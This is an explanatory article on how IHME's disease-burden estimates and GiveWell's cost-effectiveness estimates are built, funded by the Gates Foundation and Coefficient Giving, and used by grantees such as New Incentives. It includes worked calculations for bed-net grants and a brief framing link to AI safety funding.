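# Funder-produced numbers in global health and philanthropy, and what they imply for AI safety

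## The two research operations, their funders and their grantees

Funder-produced numbers are estimates that donors use to decide what to support, made by a funder or by a research body that relies largely on a funder's money. Two organisations produce many of them in global health. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington in Seattle, estimates how much death and illness each disease causes in each place. GiveWell, a US charity evaluator, estimates how much good a dollar does when spent on a particular programme, such as mosquito nets in Côte d'Ivoire. The Gates Foundation provides most of IHME's budget. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has historically been the largest single donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook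 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Grantees have good reason to notice which numbers their funders believe. It is less clear whether those numbers have changed what grantees work on and, if so, whether the funders persuaded them or only pressured them. The same questions arise in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, because one large funder there has also published influential analyses.

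### A charity that changed its programme

Svetha Janumpalli founded New Incentives in 2011 to promote conditional cash transfers, small payments to people who use a health service. From 2014 the charity paid pregnant women with HIV in Nigeria to give birth in clinics and to get treatment that protects the baby. It could not reach enough such women to justify the running costs, so in 2015 it extended the offer to other women with high-risk pregnancies. GiveWell, which had already recommended several small grants to the charity, then reviewed the independent evidence on whether clinic births reduce infant deaths, and decided not to make promoting them one of its priority programmes. GiveWell's *New Incentives* (2018) says only that, after "conversations with GiveWell", the charity switched to paying parents who bring infants for vaccination, which was a priority programme.

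In line with the decision, Good Ventures granted $368,587 in November 2016 on GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell (2017) earmarked $205,024 of this for closing down the clinic-birth programme and $163,563 for a vaccination pilot. A year later, New Incentives received $5.9 million to run the new programme through a randomised trial. The programme paid only about $1.40 for each of the first four vaccine visits. The trial found a substantial rise in vaccination, and GiveWell named New Incentives a top charity in 2020. GiveWell has since directed more than $120 million to the programme, according to its *Lookback* (2025).

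Janumpalli describes the switch as a change of mind. She told a 2023 conference of effective altruists, people who try to use evidence of impact to guide charity, that her team had been emotionally attached to the old programme, but that GiveWell's objectivity had inspired her. The charity's summary of the talk, New Incentives' *Svetha Janumpalli at EA Global* (2023), adds a rather different explanation, that funding linked to cost-effectiveness "shaped New Incentives' values and behavior". In its own timeline entry about the switch, New Incentives credits the evidence and does not mention GiveWell.

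The charity's financial position suggests a less comfortable reading. GiveWell (2016) recorded that in early 2016 New Incentives expected to run out of money by April, and that Good Ventures and one family foundation were its only promising sources of funding to fill the gap. GiveWell's staff gave it a 40% chance of still operating in 2019. They also wrote that if the evidence on clinic births disappointed them, they would most likely give further work on the charity a lower priority. A small organisation in that position would feel pressure to satisfy its funder even if nobody threatened it. On the other hand, New Incentives had begun exploring vaccination payments in the autumn of 2014, so its staff were already familiar with the idea when GiveWell gave its verdict on clinic births.

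All of these accounts can be true together.

### IHME and the Gates Foundation

The burden estimates are older than the foundation that now pays for them. In the early 1990s the World Bank wanted a comparative study of ill health worldwide. Christopher Murray, Alan Lopez and Dean Jamison produced one, the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), with support from Harvard University and the World Health Organization (WHO). Its results appeared in the Bank's 1993 World Development Report, along with a new unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which counts a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Until then, WHO programmes devoted to single diseases had made most such estimates. *Metric partnerships*, a history of the GBD by Tichenor and Sridhar (2020), reports that these leaned heavily towards overestimation. One declared aim of the GBD was to take the measurement of diseases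 away from people who were campaigning about them.

Bill Gates read the 1993 report while deciding what to do with his Microsoft fortune. In *Foreword*, written for a later edition of a companion study, Gates and Gates recall their shock that 11 million young children were dying every year of preventable causes, and write that "Every page screamed out that human life was not being valued". They were excited that a small number of diseases caused most of the harm and that prevention was often cheap. IHME's *Tackling diarrhea* (2017) reports that Gates, speaking at a GBD anniversary event, singled out rotavirus, which caused about half of the diarrhoea deaths and for which a vaccine existed that only rich children were getting. This is a fairly clean instance of figures changing someone's mind, since Gates was not yet paying for them and had no funder to please. However, the story comes from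 people who were funding the study by the time they told it and had reason to tell it well.

Murray meanwhile took the work to WHO. In 2000 the agency used burden estimates to rank its member states' health systems, and countries near the bottom complained loudly. The project depended on protection from WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland. When she left in 2003, Murray left too, for Harvard. He had met Gates around the time the foundation was starting up, and the foundation had decided early on to use GBD figures to set its priorities, according to *Why invest in health evidence?* (Cheney 2017). In 2007 Murray pitched the foundation an institute of his own.

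The foundation contributed $105 million and the university $20 million, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Historic gift helps launch global health metrics institute*. The founding board included Brundtland; Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who later became WHO's Director-General; and Julio Frenk, a former Mexican health minister then working for the Gates Foundation. IHME adopted the principle that the people who measure health programmes should be separate from those who design, run or promote them.

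In January 2017 the Gates Foundation (2017) announced another $279 million over ten years. The institute had by then grown from three employees to more than 300. A third core grant followed in the summer of 2026. The foundation's database entry, *University of Washington Foundation* (2026), lists it as $540,274,821 over 126 months. The University of Washington announced the gift in August and said the GBD would grow from roughly 925 locations to nearly 5,000, extending the estimates far below the national level. The three core grants together exceed $920 million, and the annual rate has risen from about $10 million to about $51 million, before adjusting for inflation. But IHME told GeekWire that the newest grant keeps it at a "steady state", with no significant hiring planned. The foundation provides about 60% of IHME's budget, and the rest comes from US federal grants, projects with other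 countries and other philanthropies.

Tichenor and Sridhar call the foundation the most direct consumer of the data. They note that outsiders cannot tell how far the estimates guide its grants, because it does not publish its reasons for funding things. In July 2026, the month it committed the $540 million, the foundation also gave the health charity Vital Strategies $467,592 for a seven-month study of how public health decision-makers use burden estimates (Gates Foundation, *Vital Strategies, Inc*, 2026).

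### GiveWell, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

By GiveWell's own account, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld also started in 2007, with $300,000 from former co-workers. Their research reached a very large donor in 2011, when they met Tuna and Moskovitz, who were setting up Good Ventures and planned to give away most of their wealth. Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April. By the following summer the two organisations intended to "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. As Karnofsky (2012) explains in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, they kept a common list of priorities and tried to share confidential material. Tuna would refer funding requests in areas GiveWell was handling to GiveWell instead of evaluating them herself. Each side kept full legal authority over its own money. Karnofsky thought the arrangement was unusual and acknowledged that it might turn out to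 be a bad idea.

Their joint project, GiveWell Labs, looked for promising causes well outside global health. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion, according to its *Our History*. Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell, which is reason enough to expect the two to think alike.

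GiveWell's most recent full accounts cover February 2025 to January 2026. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell raised $616 million in that period and directed $427 million to 67 organisations. Malaria Consortium, which distributes nets and preventive drugs, received about $88 million across several programmes, while a Swiss university received less than $10,000. Coefficient Giving also received $1.85 million to follow up some education trials. Donors let GiveWell decide where to send about 95% of the money raised.

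Coefficient Giving's share of that year's total was $100 million, or 16%, the last instalment of a three-year commitment. In July 2026 it raised its commitment for the year to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced the increase and reported that GiveWell's research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years. On 30 November Coefficient Giving committed a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Of that, $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion is for malaria over both years, partly through a new partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. If GiveWell's other donors give in 2026 what they gave in 2025, about $516 million, Coefficient Giving will supply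 roughly two thirds of that year's total.

### Who measures and who decides

IHME is a grantee that measures problems and makes no grants, so a health ministry or charity that disputes a GBD figure loses no money from IHME. The figure affects their funding only if the Gates Foundation or another donor acts on it. A burden estimate also doesn't show whether a disease has a cheap remedy. The financial dependence that is easiest to document here is IHME's own. Tichenor and Sridhar argue that the foundation's demand for deliverables partly governs the institute's work, which is why they class it as closer to a think tank than to an ordinary university department.

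The same people at GiveWell rate programmes and recommend grants. For example, those who judge that paying for clinic births is not a priority also recommend whether the charity doing it gets another year of funding. Coefficient Giving has been at least a formal check on this, because it usually paid grantees directly and could reject any grant that GiveWell recommended. For the new malaria money, Reid wrote that Coefficient Giving will instead give the funds to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself.

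The two operations are also connected, because GiveWell's model of the vaccination programme uses the GBD's death rates for individual Nigerian states. Estimates that the Gates Foundation paid for therefore help determine where GiveWell's donors fund New Incentives to work.

### Persuasion, selection, pressure and shared inputs

A funder and its grantees can come to agree in at least four ways, and each ought to leave different traces.

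Persuasion means that people at the grantee consider a number and the reasoning behind it and come to believe it. If this is what happens, organisations should change what they do when an analysis comes out, whether or not a grant depends on it, and so should some that take no money from the funder. Staff should be able to explain the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and the change should outlast the grant. The funder should also revise its numbers sometimes, because grantees will win some honest arguments about an estimate.

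Selection can change a field without anyone changing their mind. The funder picks organisations that already agree with it, those organisations grow, others shrink or never start, and after ten years the field looks converted. If this is what happened, we would expect agreement to come before the first grant, individual organisations to stay much as they were, and the funded group to change through entry and exit. New Incentives partly fits this pattern. GiveWell described it in 2017 as "aligned with us" in its aims, and in a later review, *New Incentives*, credited it with sharing GiveWell's focus on cost-effectiveness "to an unusual level" among its grantees. But a funder can select a charity for its attitude and also persuade it about a programme, since a charity that cares about cost-effectiveness can be moved by a cost-effectiveness estimate.

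Pressure means that a grantee goes along with its funder because it fears losing money if it disagrees. If pressure is at work, staff should say different things in confidence than under their own names. Changes of programme should cluster around renewal dates, organisations with plenty of other income should dissent more openly, and a grantee should drift back to its old work once the money stops. Pressure is the hardest of the four to see, since a frightened grantee and a convinced one write much the same annual report. New Incentives' staff reviewed GiveWell's pages about the charity before publication. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't help distinguish pressure from conviction, because a grantee would approve the account in either case.

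Shared inputs can produce agreement between a funder and a grantee without either influencing the other, because both work from the same data. A donor, a charity and a ministry can each open the GBD and conclude that the same Nigerian states have the worst child mortality. If shared inputs explain the agreement, organisations with no financial tie should agree about as closely as a funder and its grantees do. Their conclusions should all shift together when IHME revises its estimates, and should differ where they draw on different sources. Gates told the 2017 anniversary audience that having one place to look was a merit of the study, because "we're all looking and seeing the same trends". But any error in the study also reaches everyone who uses its figures, and GiveWell acknowledged that, as of December 2024, it had not yet established whether the GBD's differences between states were real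 or statistical noise. A donor that pays for the common database also has influence over the whole field, even if it never speaks to a single charity about its programme.

Some of these explanations are more likely than others because of how the two operations work. IHME doesn't make grants, so any pressure from a GBD figure has to come through a donor, whose funding decision should be identifiable. GiveWell's estimates and money tend to arrive together, which makes the New Incentives case hard to interpret. Their effects are easier to tell apart when an estimate changes while a grantee's funding is secure, or when GiveWell changes its funding bar, the level of cost-effectiveness it normally requires, without having learned anything new about the programme.

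## How burden estimates and cost-effectiveness estimates are calculated

A funder's number is built from different kinds of inputs, and these partly determine whether it can persuade anyone. IHME and GiveWell both combine measurements, value judgements and a good deal of educated guessing. A charity that doubts a death count can compare it with a household survey or a second set of estimates, but it has no similar way to check the judgement that preventing one child's death does as much good as doubling 116 people's consumption for a year.

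### Years of life lost

The DALY has two parts:

DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL stands for years of life lost, the gap between a person's age at death and the age they might have reached. YLD stands for years lived with disability, the time spent in poor health, scaled by severity. "Disability" here means any loss of health, from migraine to blindness. Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, estimate that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023.

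Calculating YLL requires choosing a life expectancy to measure each death against. IHME applies one reference life table to everyone, which lists how many more years a person could expect to live at each age. If it used each country's own life expectancy, a child's death in Chad would count for less than a child's death in Japan. IHME builds the table from the longest life expectancy observed in any population above 5 million, according to *The burden of brain disorders in Norway*. For its own burden estimates, WHO uses a projection of the highest life expectancy in the world in 2050, which is 92 years at birth for both sexes, according to Mathers (2020) in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*.

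As a simplification, suppose that everyone would otherwise live to exactly 92. A death at age 2 then costs 90 years and a death at 60 costs 32, so the child's death counts 2.8 times as much. (A real life table gives the 60-year-old a little more, because anyone who reaches 60 has already survived the risks of earlier life.)

The early editions of the GBD made the gap much smaller. They discounted future years at 3% a year, as economists often do with money, so a healthy year 50 years away counted for only about 22% of a healthy year now. If L is the number of years lost and r is the discount rate, the discounted loss is

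(1 − e^(−rL)) / r

With r at 0.03, the child's 90 years shrink to about 31 and the older person's 32 years to about 21, so the ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.5. The early editions also used age weights, which gave less value to years lived in childhood and old age than to those in between.

According to Mathers, who managed WHO's burden estimates from 2002 to 2018, the GBD's researchers dropped both discounting and age weights in the 2010 edition, published at the end of 2012, and WHO then did the same. Tichenor and Sridhar date the end of age weighting to a 1997 revision instead. Mathers was on the 2010 edition's core team, so his later date is more likely to be right. Dropping both made young children's deaths count for nearly twice as much relative to those of 60-year-olds, even with the same data on deaths, so disease rankings from the 1990s aren't directly comparable with current ones.

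### Years lived with disability

For the other half of the formula, IHME multiplies the number of people who have a condition by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). If 1,000 people live for a year with a condition that has a weight of 0.237, they lose 237 healthy years between them.

Since the 2010 edition, the GBD's researchers have based the weights on surveys of tens of thousands of ordinary people in several countries, who compared short descriptions of health problems in everyday language. Tichenor and Sridhar recount that the researchers first had to settle whether doctors' opinions should count for more, and the weights remain one of the most contentious parts of the study. Most respondents have presumably never had most of the conditions, but neither have most doctors, and patients often adapt to an illness in ways that make it hard for them to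 say how much health they have lost. According to Mathers, WHO takes most of its YLD figures from IHME but has revised the weights for seven kinds of condition, including dementia, back pain and the loss of sight or hearing.

Less visible choices also affect the result. When a person has two conditions, IHME combines the weights by multiplication so that the total can't exceed 1. Weights of 0.3 and 0.4 make 0.58, not 0.7. IHME sets deaths from most mental disorders and from headaches at zero and counts suicides under self-harm, so its estimates for depression include disability but no deaths. Before the 2010 edition, all the future ill health from a new case was assigned to the year it began. Since then, IHME has counted only the ill health people experience in a given year, but it still counts all the future years lost to a death in the year the person dies.

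### Assigning deaths to causes and filling the gaps

A burden estimate also needs a cause for every death. Where doctors fill in death certificates, IHME starts from those, but many list a cause too vague to use, such as senility, heart failure or an unspecified cancer. IHME calls these entries garbage codes and uses algorithms to reassign the deaths to more plausible underlying causes. According to *Chronic Disease and Disability in the United States*, it does this for 12.6% of US deaths, ranging from 8.4% in South Dakota to 21.3% in Alabama. The United States is a rich country with nearly complete death registration, so figures for poor countries need far more correction.

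In much of Africa and south Asia, many people die without a doctor present, and nobody issues a death certificate. Researchers then rely on verbal autopsy. An interviewer asks the family, often months later, about the symptoms before the death, and a doctor or computer program uses the answers to choose a likely cause. This works tolerably for road accidents but much worse for children who died with a fever, because malaria, pneumonia and blood infections can look alike to a parent. How analysts interpret these interviews can change a global total. A WHO expert meeting blamed IHME's interpretation for its disputed count of adult malaria deaths.

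For many places and years there are no usable data at all, or only a survey from several years earlier. IHME fills these gaps by imputation, meaning that it puts a modelled value where a measurement is missing. *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap* lists the three main tools:

- The Cause of Death Ensemble model predicts how many people die of a given cause. IHME's analysts fit many candidate models, hide part of the data, check how well each model predicts the hidden part, and combine the results.
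- Spatiotemporal Gaussian process regression estimates a missing value from nearby years and similar places.
- DisMod-MR estimates how many people have a disease, and keeps that number consistent with new cases, recoveries and deaths.

Hiding data and predicting it is a sensible test, but analysts can only run it where they have data. The test therefore provides little evidence about accuracy in a country with hardly any death records. *Global burden of 288 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition* acknowledges that its data are particularly poor for sub-Saharan Africa and south Asia. Global health donors spend much of their money in those regions.

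Before any of these models run, IHME's staff correct the data for known biases, convert different definitions to a common one, and decide how much to trust each source. Mathers writes that they don't usually document these steps fully, and that outsiders can't in practice replicate even specific results. Mathers ran a rival set of estimates and may not be neutral about IHME, but the same article also includes a story that is awkward for WHO. Mathers was responsible for clearing all WHO's health statistics from 2003 to mid-2017, and recalls only one occasion when senior managers didn't fully support WHO's standard methods under pressure from a member state. WHO had no data for that country, so it had used a value imputed by IHME, which it could not fully defend.

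IHME publishes uncertainty ranges for its estimates, but these don't cover the choice of life table or the decision to stop discounting. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* explains that every new edition replaces the whole series back to 1990, so a country's estimated malaria death rate for 2010 can still change in 2025. More than 14,000 collaborators contribute to the study, but according to Mathers, IHME does most of the analysis centrally and controls the analytical decisions.

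### From the cost of a net to a death averted

A burden figure like IHME's shows how many children malaria kills, and GiveWell estimates how many of them a particular grant would save. In December 2024, GiveWell recommended $96 million for a charity called the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) to buy about 35 million insecticide-treated nets for Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Nigeria and Zambia. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* sets out a simplified version of the calculation for Nigeria, starting from an arbitrary $1 million.

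The first step is to estimate the cost of reaching a child. A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, but GiveWell estimates that reaching one child under five in Nigeria costs $20.20, because older people sleep under many of the nets and about a quarter of the nets go unused. At that price, $1 million reaches about 49,500 young children.

Some of those children would have slept under a net anyway, because clinics also hand out nets. GiveWell estimates the share at 22%, which leaves about 38,500 additional children. It had previously assumed 5% to 10%. Raising the estimate cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of nets by 20% to 25%, though GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) reports that this changed no grant decisions.

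Nets tear and lose their insecticide, so GiveWell credits each child with 1.2 years of protection. It estimates that malaria would otherwise kill 0.68% of young children in these areas each year, and that nets prevent 55% of those deaths. The effect comes from trials. GiveWell's starting point is a 68% reduction with fully effective nets, and its model includes a separate calculation of how far mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide weakens the protection. Multiplying everything together gives

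38,500 × 1.2 × 0.0068 × 0.55 ≈ 173 deaths averted

GiveWell rounds this to about 170, or $5,875 per young child's death averted.

The death rate is probably the hardest of these inputs to get right. GiveWell combines several sources, weighting them equally because it doesn't know which to trust more. It adds deaths that malaria helped cause but that were recorded under other causes. It also adjusts the national rate for the area where the nets will go, then moves the result part of the way back to the national average because it considers local figures unreliable. It moved the rate halfway back for Chad and Zambia and three quarters of the way back for the DRC, with no formula to determine these fractions. Alongside the grant, GiveWell's staff forecast a 50% chance that by December 2026 their estimate of malaria death rates in these countries would have changed by more than a quarter.

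### Moral weights

GiveWell converts every outcome into units of value so that it can compare nets with programmes that raise incomes or treat disabilities. One unit is the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell values averting the death of a child under five from malaria at 116 units, so averting the 170 deaths in the Nigerian example is worth about 19,700 units.

The figure of 116 is an average, since GiveWell gives each age its own weight. GiveWell (2025) lists 84 for a newborn, 127 for a child aged one to four, 134 for a child aged five to nine, 86 for a 40-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. A year of healthy life lost to disability is worth 2.3. GiveWell values a five-year-old's life about 60% more than a newborn's, whereas the DALY always counts a newborn's death as the greatest loss because a newborn has the most years ahead.

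GiveWell has changed its mind several times about where such weights should come from. In 2008 it hoped to avoid them by finding the best programmes under several definitions of value and letting donors choose. By 2017 it was asking its own staff, and that year it told readers that the weights rested on "our staff's personal values". In early 2019 the weights were 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. Staff knew the subject well but had little insight into the lives of the people affected, and the weights changed whenever employees joined or left.

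In 2019 GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. They valued preventing deaths, relative to raising incomes, more than GiveWell's staff did, and they valued young children's lives well above adults'. In response, GiveWell set the weights for both age groups at 100 as a compromise. It did not take the weights directly from the survey because many respondents valued a life at more than $10 million, which GiveWell did not think it could use to allocate money. The answers also varied erratically by age, with respondents valuing seven- and eight-year-olds, for example, far more than six- or nine-year-olds. GiveWell (2020) concluded that the questions had been very hard to answer and that it did not really trust the results to reflect people's preferences accurately.

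The 2020 version, which is still largely in use, added a survey of about 70 of GiveWell's largest donors. GiveWell asked them only to compare deaths at different ages, not to weigh lives against income. It built its age curve with 60% of the weight on the donors' answers, 30% on standard years of life lost and 10% on the 2018 weights of one staff member, James Snowden, whose views were close to the staff median. GiveWell used years of life lost in place of the results of the survey in Ghana and Kenya, which were too jagged to use. It kept the average value of a malaria death, across under-fives and everyone older, at 100.

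So the people the programmes serve influenced how much a life counts relative to income, while donors had the most influence on how much each age counts. GiveWell acknowledges that the donors were not very diverse and knew little about the lives in question. It chose the donors' answers partly because they were quick to collect and, unlike the other sources, distinguished between a stillbirth, a newborn's death and a death at age one. It also wanted donors to know what they were paying for.

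The curves from donors, staff and years of life lost have similar shapes, so the choice of 60% matters less than it might. Switching from the 2019 weights to the 2020 ones made the life-saving top charities look only 4% to 13% better relative to cash transfers. GiveWell's values are also not far from those of other institutions. In 2017, it calculated that their values implied about 93 units for a young child's death and 75 for an older person's, while its own current figures for malaria are 116 and 73.

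The relative value placed on saving lives and raising incomes matters much more. In one GiveWell example, doubling the value of extra consumption would move a life-saving programme from 10 times the benchmark to 12, because children who avoid malaria also earn more later. A programme that raises incomes would go from 6 times to 12, matching the first without any new evidence about either. GiveWell funds few programmes aimed mainly at income, and a charity that runs them would have reason to care about this ratio, which is based on one difficult survey and GiveWell's interpretation of it.

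GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and describes it as "a number of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments". One of its spreadsheets lets readers enter their own weights. In 2020, it also said that it did not want the weights to swing wildly from year to year, partly because that would make it hard for charities to engage with GiveWell.

### The benchmark and the funding bar

GiveWell bases its standard for how much good a dollar should do on the value of extra consumption for very poor people. It estimates the cost of doubling the consumption of someone living on $2.15 a day (adjusted for local prices). According to GiveWell (2026), this comes to about 0.003 units of value per dollar, or roughly $333 per unit.

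This benchmark used to be GiveWell's estimate for cash transfers by the charity GiveDirectly. GiveWell separated the two in November 2025, after new research led it to raise its estimate for GiveDirectly's programme to three or four times the benchmark. It says it chose the new method partly because it gave a value close to the old one, which kept past and present estimates comparable. The benchmark therefore describes an idealised gift of consumption and leaves out any effect that real cash transfers have on health, deaths or the wider local economy.

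In the Nigerian example, dividing 19,700 units by $1 million gives 0.0197 units per dollar, about 6 times the benchmark. (Dividing by exactly 0.003 gives 6.6, so GiveWell's unrounded benchmark must be slightly higher.) This counts only the prevention of young children's deaths, which makes up half of the benefits in the model. Preventing older people's deaths makes up 20%, and higher earnings in adulthood make up 30%. Including these doubles the result to about 12 times the benchmark.

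GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and drawbacks outside the main model, takes off 4% for factors specific to AMF, and takes off 15% because other funders may spend less on nets if GiveWell pays for them.

12 × 1.53 × 0.96 × 0.85 ≈ 15

The final estimate is 15x, GiveWell's notation for 15 times the benchmark. It already includes a 33% reduction because the grant would mostly bring forward net campaigns in Nigeria that would have happened later anyway.

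Without the 53% for additional benefits, the result would be about 10x. The estimate of increased earnings is also uncertain. GiveWell estimates that each case of childhood malaria averted raises adult income by 0.6% for 40 years, based mainly on two studies of the effects of past campaigns to eradicate malaria in the Americas and India. It reduces the effects found in those studies because they might not replicate, or might not apply to African children today.

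GiveWell also tested how much its estimate changes when it varies one input at a time. Each range below runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of GiveWell's beliefs about that input, so GiveWell thinks the true value is as likely to fall outside the range as inside it.

| Input for Nigeria | Best guess | Range | Resulting multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per young child reached | $20.20 | $15.15 to $25.25 | 20x to 12x |
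| Children who would have had a net anyway | 22% | 14% to 30% | 16x to 14x |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 10x to 19x |
| Yearly malaria death rate under age five | 0.68% | 0.34% to 1.02% | 7x to 22x |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 55% | 44% to 66% | 12x to 18x |
| Additional benefits and drawbacks | +53% | +40% to +66% | 14x to 16x |
| Other funders spending less | −15% | −26% to −3% | 13x to 17x |

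The malaria death rate affects the estimate most. With the rate at the low end of its range, the grant would have fallen below the 8x funding bar at the time. The bar has been 6x since May 2026, and the same pessimistic estimate would now pass.

For a $10 million grant, the bar translates into units as follows:

$10,000,000 × 0.003 × 6 = 180,000 units

At 10x, the grant would have to produce 300,000 units. If all the good came from preventing young children's deaths from malaria, at 116 units each, the grant would have to avert about 1,550 deaths at 6x and about 2,590 at 10x. That is roughly $6,400 per death at 6x and $3,900 at 10x.

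Few grants work like that. If a net programme only just met the 6x bar and half its value came from saving young children's lives, as in the Nigerian model, it would need to avert about 780 young children's deaths. The rest of its value would come from older people's survival and higher earnings. A clubfoot programme could meet the bar without preventing any deaths. GiveWell values a lifetime free of the disability at 30 units, so 6,000 successful treatments would be enough. Counting only deaths would make that programme look worthless. GiveWell's units also undercount some benefits, though to a lesser degree, because GiveWell has not yet modelled autonomy, mental health or freedom from stigma in much depth. As a partial check, in 2023 it compared nets with the talking therapy offered by the charity StrongMinds, using people's reported life satisfaction instead of its usual weights, and estimated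 that nets still did about four times as much good per dollar.

The bar is a funding threshold, not an estimate. GiveWell (2026) sets it at a level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, so the bar falls when donors promise more money and rises when they promise less. When GiveWell lowered it from 8x to 6x, a programme at 7x became eligible although the evidence about it had not changed. Coefficient Giving calculates that its own bar for global health grants is now equivalent to roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units. Its first stated reason for its larger commitment to GiveWell was to bring the two bars closer together, since moving money to the funder with the higher bar would do more good at no extra cost.

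GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. It uses them mainly to decide whether a programme is above its funding bar, and when two estimates are close it relies heavily on other things, such as an organisation's track record. GiveWell also describes the analyses as the most important single input into its grant recommendations. This is consistent with the warning, because a rough number can still separate a programme at 15x from one at 2x. But funding for a charity near the bar may depend on differences much smaller than the error in the estimate.

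### GiveWell's use of IHME's figures

GiveWell gets much of its information about death and disease from IHME. Until recently it relied almost exclusively on the GBD for death rates in its bed-net model, and it called IHME its "preferred source" for mortality data. The model's spreadsheet includes a sheet of burden and population figures downloaded from IHME. GiveWell uses the GBD, along with WHO data, to estimate how many older people die of malaria for each young child who does. It also usually starts from IHME's disability weights. For clubfoot it uses the 0.237 in the earlier example, which is the weight for a condition it considers comparable.

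IHME's data also affect GiveWell's moral weights. The value GiveWell assigns to averting a malaria death depends on the ages at which people die of malaria, which it takes from IHME. When GiveWell replaced the 2017 edition of the GBD with the 2019 edition in 2021, the value of averting a death at age five or over fell 12%, from 83.1 to 73.2, although GiveWell had not changed its view of the worth of a life at any age.

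GiveWell has relied less on IHME's burden data since 2024. In 2023 it set out to find mistakes in its top charity research, and one mistake it found was taking this data too much at face value. It now averages the GBD with recent household surveys, where it can find them, and with estimates from the UN Inter-agency Group for Child Mortality Estimation (UN IGME), which brings together UNICEF, WHO, the World Bank and the UN's population division. For the December 2024 grant, this raised the estimated malaria burden by 72% in Chad, 14% in Nigeria and 10% in the DRC, and left Zambia's about the same.

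GiveWell estimates that using several sources instead of one led it to make about $34 million of grants in 2024 that it otherwise would not have made, and to turn down about $14 million that it would have approved, out of roughly $340 million. Most of the additional funding went to malaria programmes in Chad, where GiveWell concluded that IHME's figures were far too low. It also decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra, where it had overestimated the burden. Changing editions of the GBD could also have large effects. Estimates for vitamin A supplements fell substantially when GiveWell tried the 2021 edition in place of the 2019 one, and it now uses both, together with UN figures.

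GiveWell's largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the DRC in 2026, shows the new practice. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes three sources for the overall death rate of children: the GBD, UN IGME and a household survey from 2023–2024. GiveWell had only the GBD and UN IGME for the share of deaths due to malaria, and it considered both imprecise. It looked for other evidence and found a study of tissue samples from people who had died in Sierra Leone. Malaria had contributed to about 43% of those deaths. GiveWell called this broadly similar to its own estimate of 56% for the DRC. That description is generous, because 56% is nearly a third higher and the samples came from another country.

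GiveWell also used the household survey for a more direct test, comparing children born in the year after a net campaign with children born just before one, in rural areas where malaria is common. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* reports that mortality was 16% lower among the children born after a campaign, while GiveWell's model implied a reduction of at most about 14%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison can't rule out no effect by itself. The evidence was stronger when GiveWell tested all the groups born after a campaign together, and it has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. This kind of test is valuable because it measures deaths in households and doesn't depend on a model of which deaths malaria caused.

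IHME and GiveWell are therefore not independent cases, and shared inputs could explain some of the overlap between the charities that the Gates Foundation and GiveWell fund. The moral weights, cost estimates and funding bar are GiveWell's own, so disagreements about those are easier to trace to GiveWell. Averaging IHME's figures with the UN's helps, but probably less than it seems to, because both groups start from censuses, household surveys and registers of births and deaths, and both rely on models where those data are sparse.

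## Grant records compared with the numbers

If a funder allocates money according to its numbers, grantees have a reason to use those numbers too, whatever they think of the reasoning behind them. Several groups of researchers have checked whether spending follows the numbers by comparing grant databases with estimates of disease burden. They found that donors' spending matches burden poorly across diseases, but often quite well across countries for the same disease.

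### The Gates Foundation's first decade of grants

McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, collected every global health grant from January 1998 to December 2007 that they could find on the foundation's websites. They found 1,094 grants, worth $8.95 billion in awards, not spending. They sorted the grants by the recipient's location, the type of organisation, the activity and the disease, and split the money evenly when a grant covered several categories. Many grant descriptions were so short or vague that the team had to check the recipient's website or make an educated guess. Two of the researchers then reviewed the classifications and went over the 200 largest grants again.

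Twenty organisations received 65% of the money. PATH, a Seattle non-profit that mostly used its grants for medical research and development, received $949 million. International bodies such as WHO and the vaccine alliance GAVI received 40% of the total. Of the rest, 82% went to recipients in the United States and 5% to recipients in low- and middle-income countries. By disease, HIV/AIDS received 17.9%, malaria 13.7% and tuberculosis 10.8%, compared with 2.7% for malnutrition and 2.0% for maternal health. The eighth-largest grant was the $105 million that created IHME.

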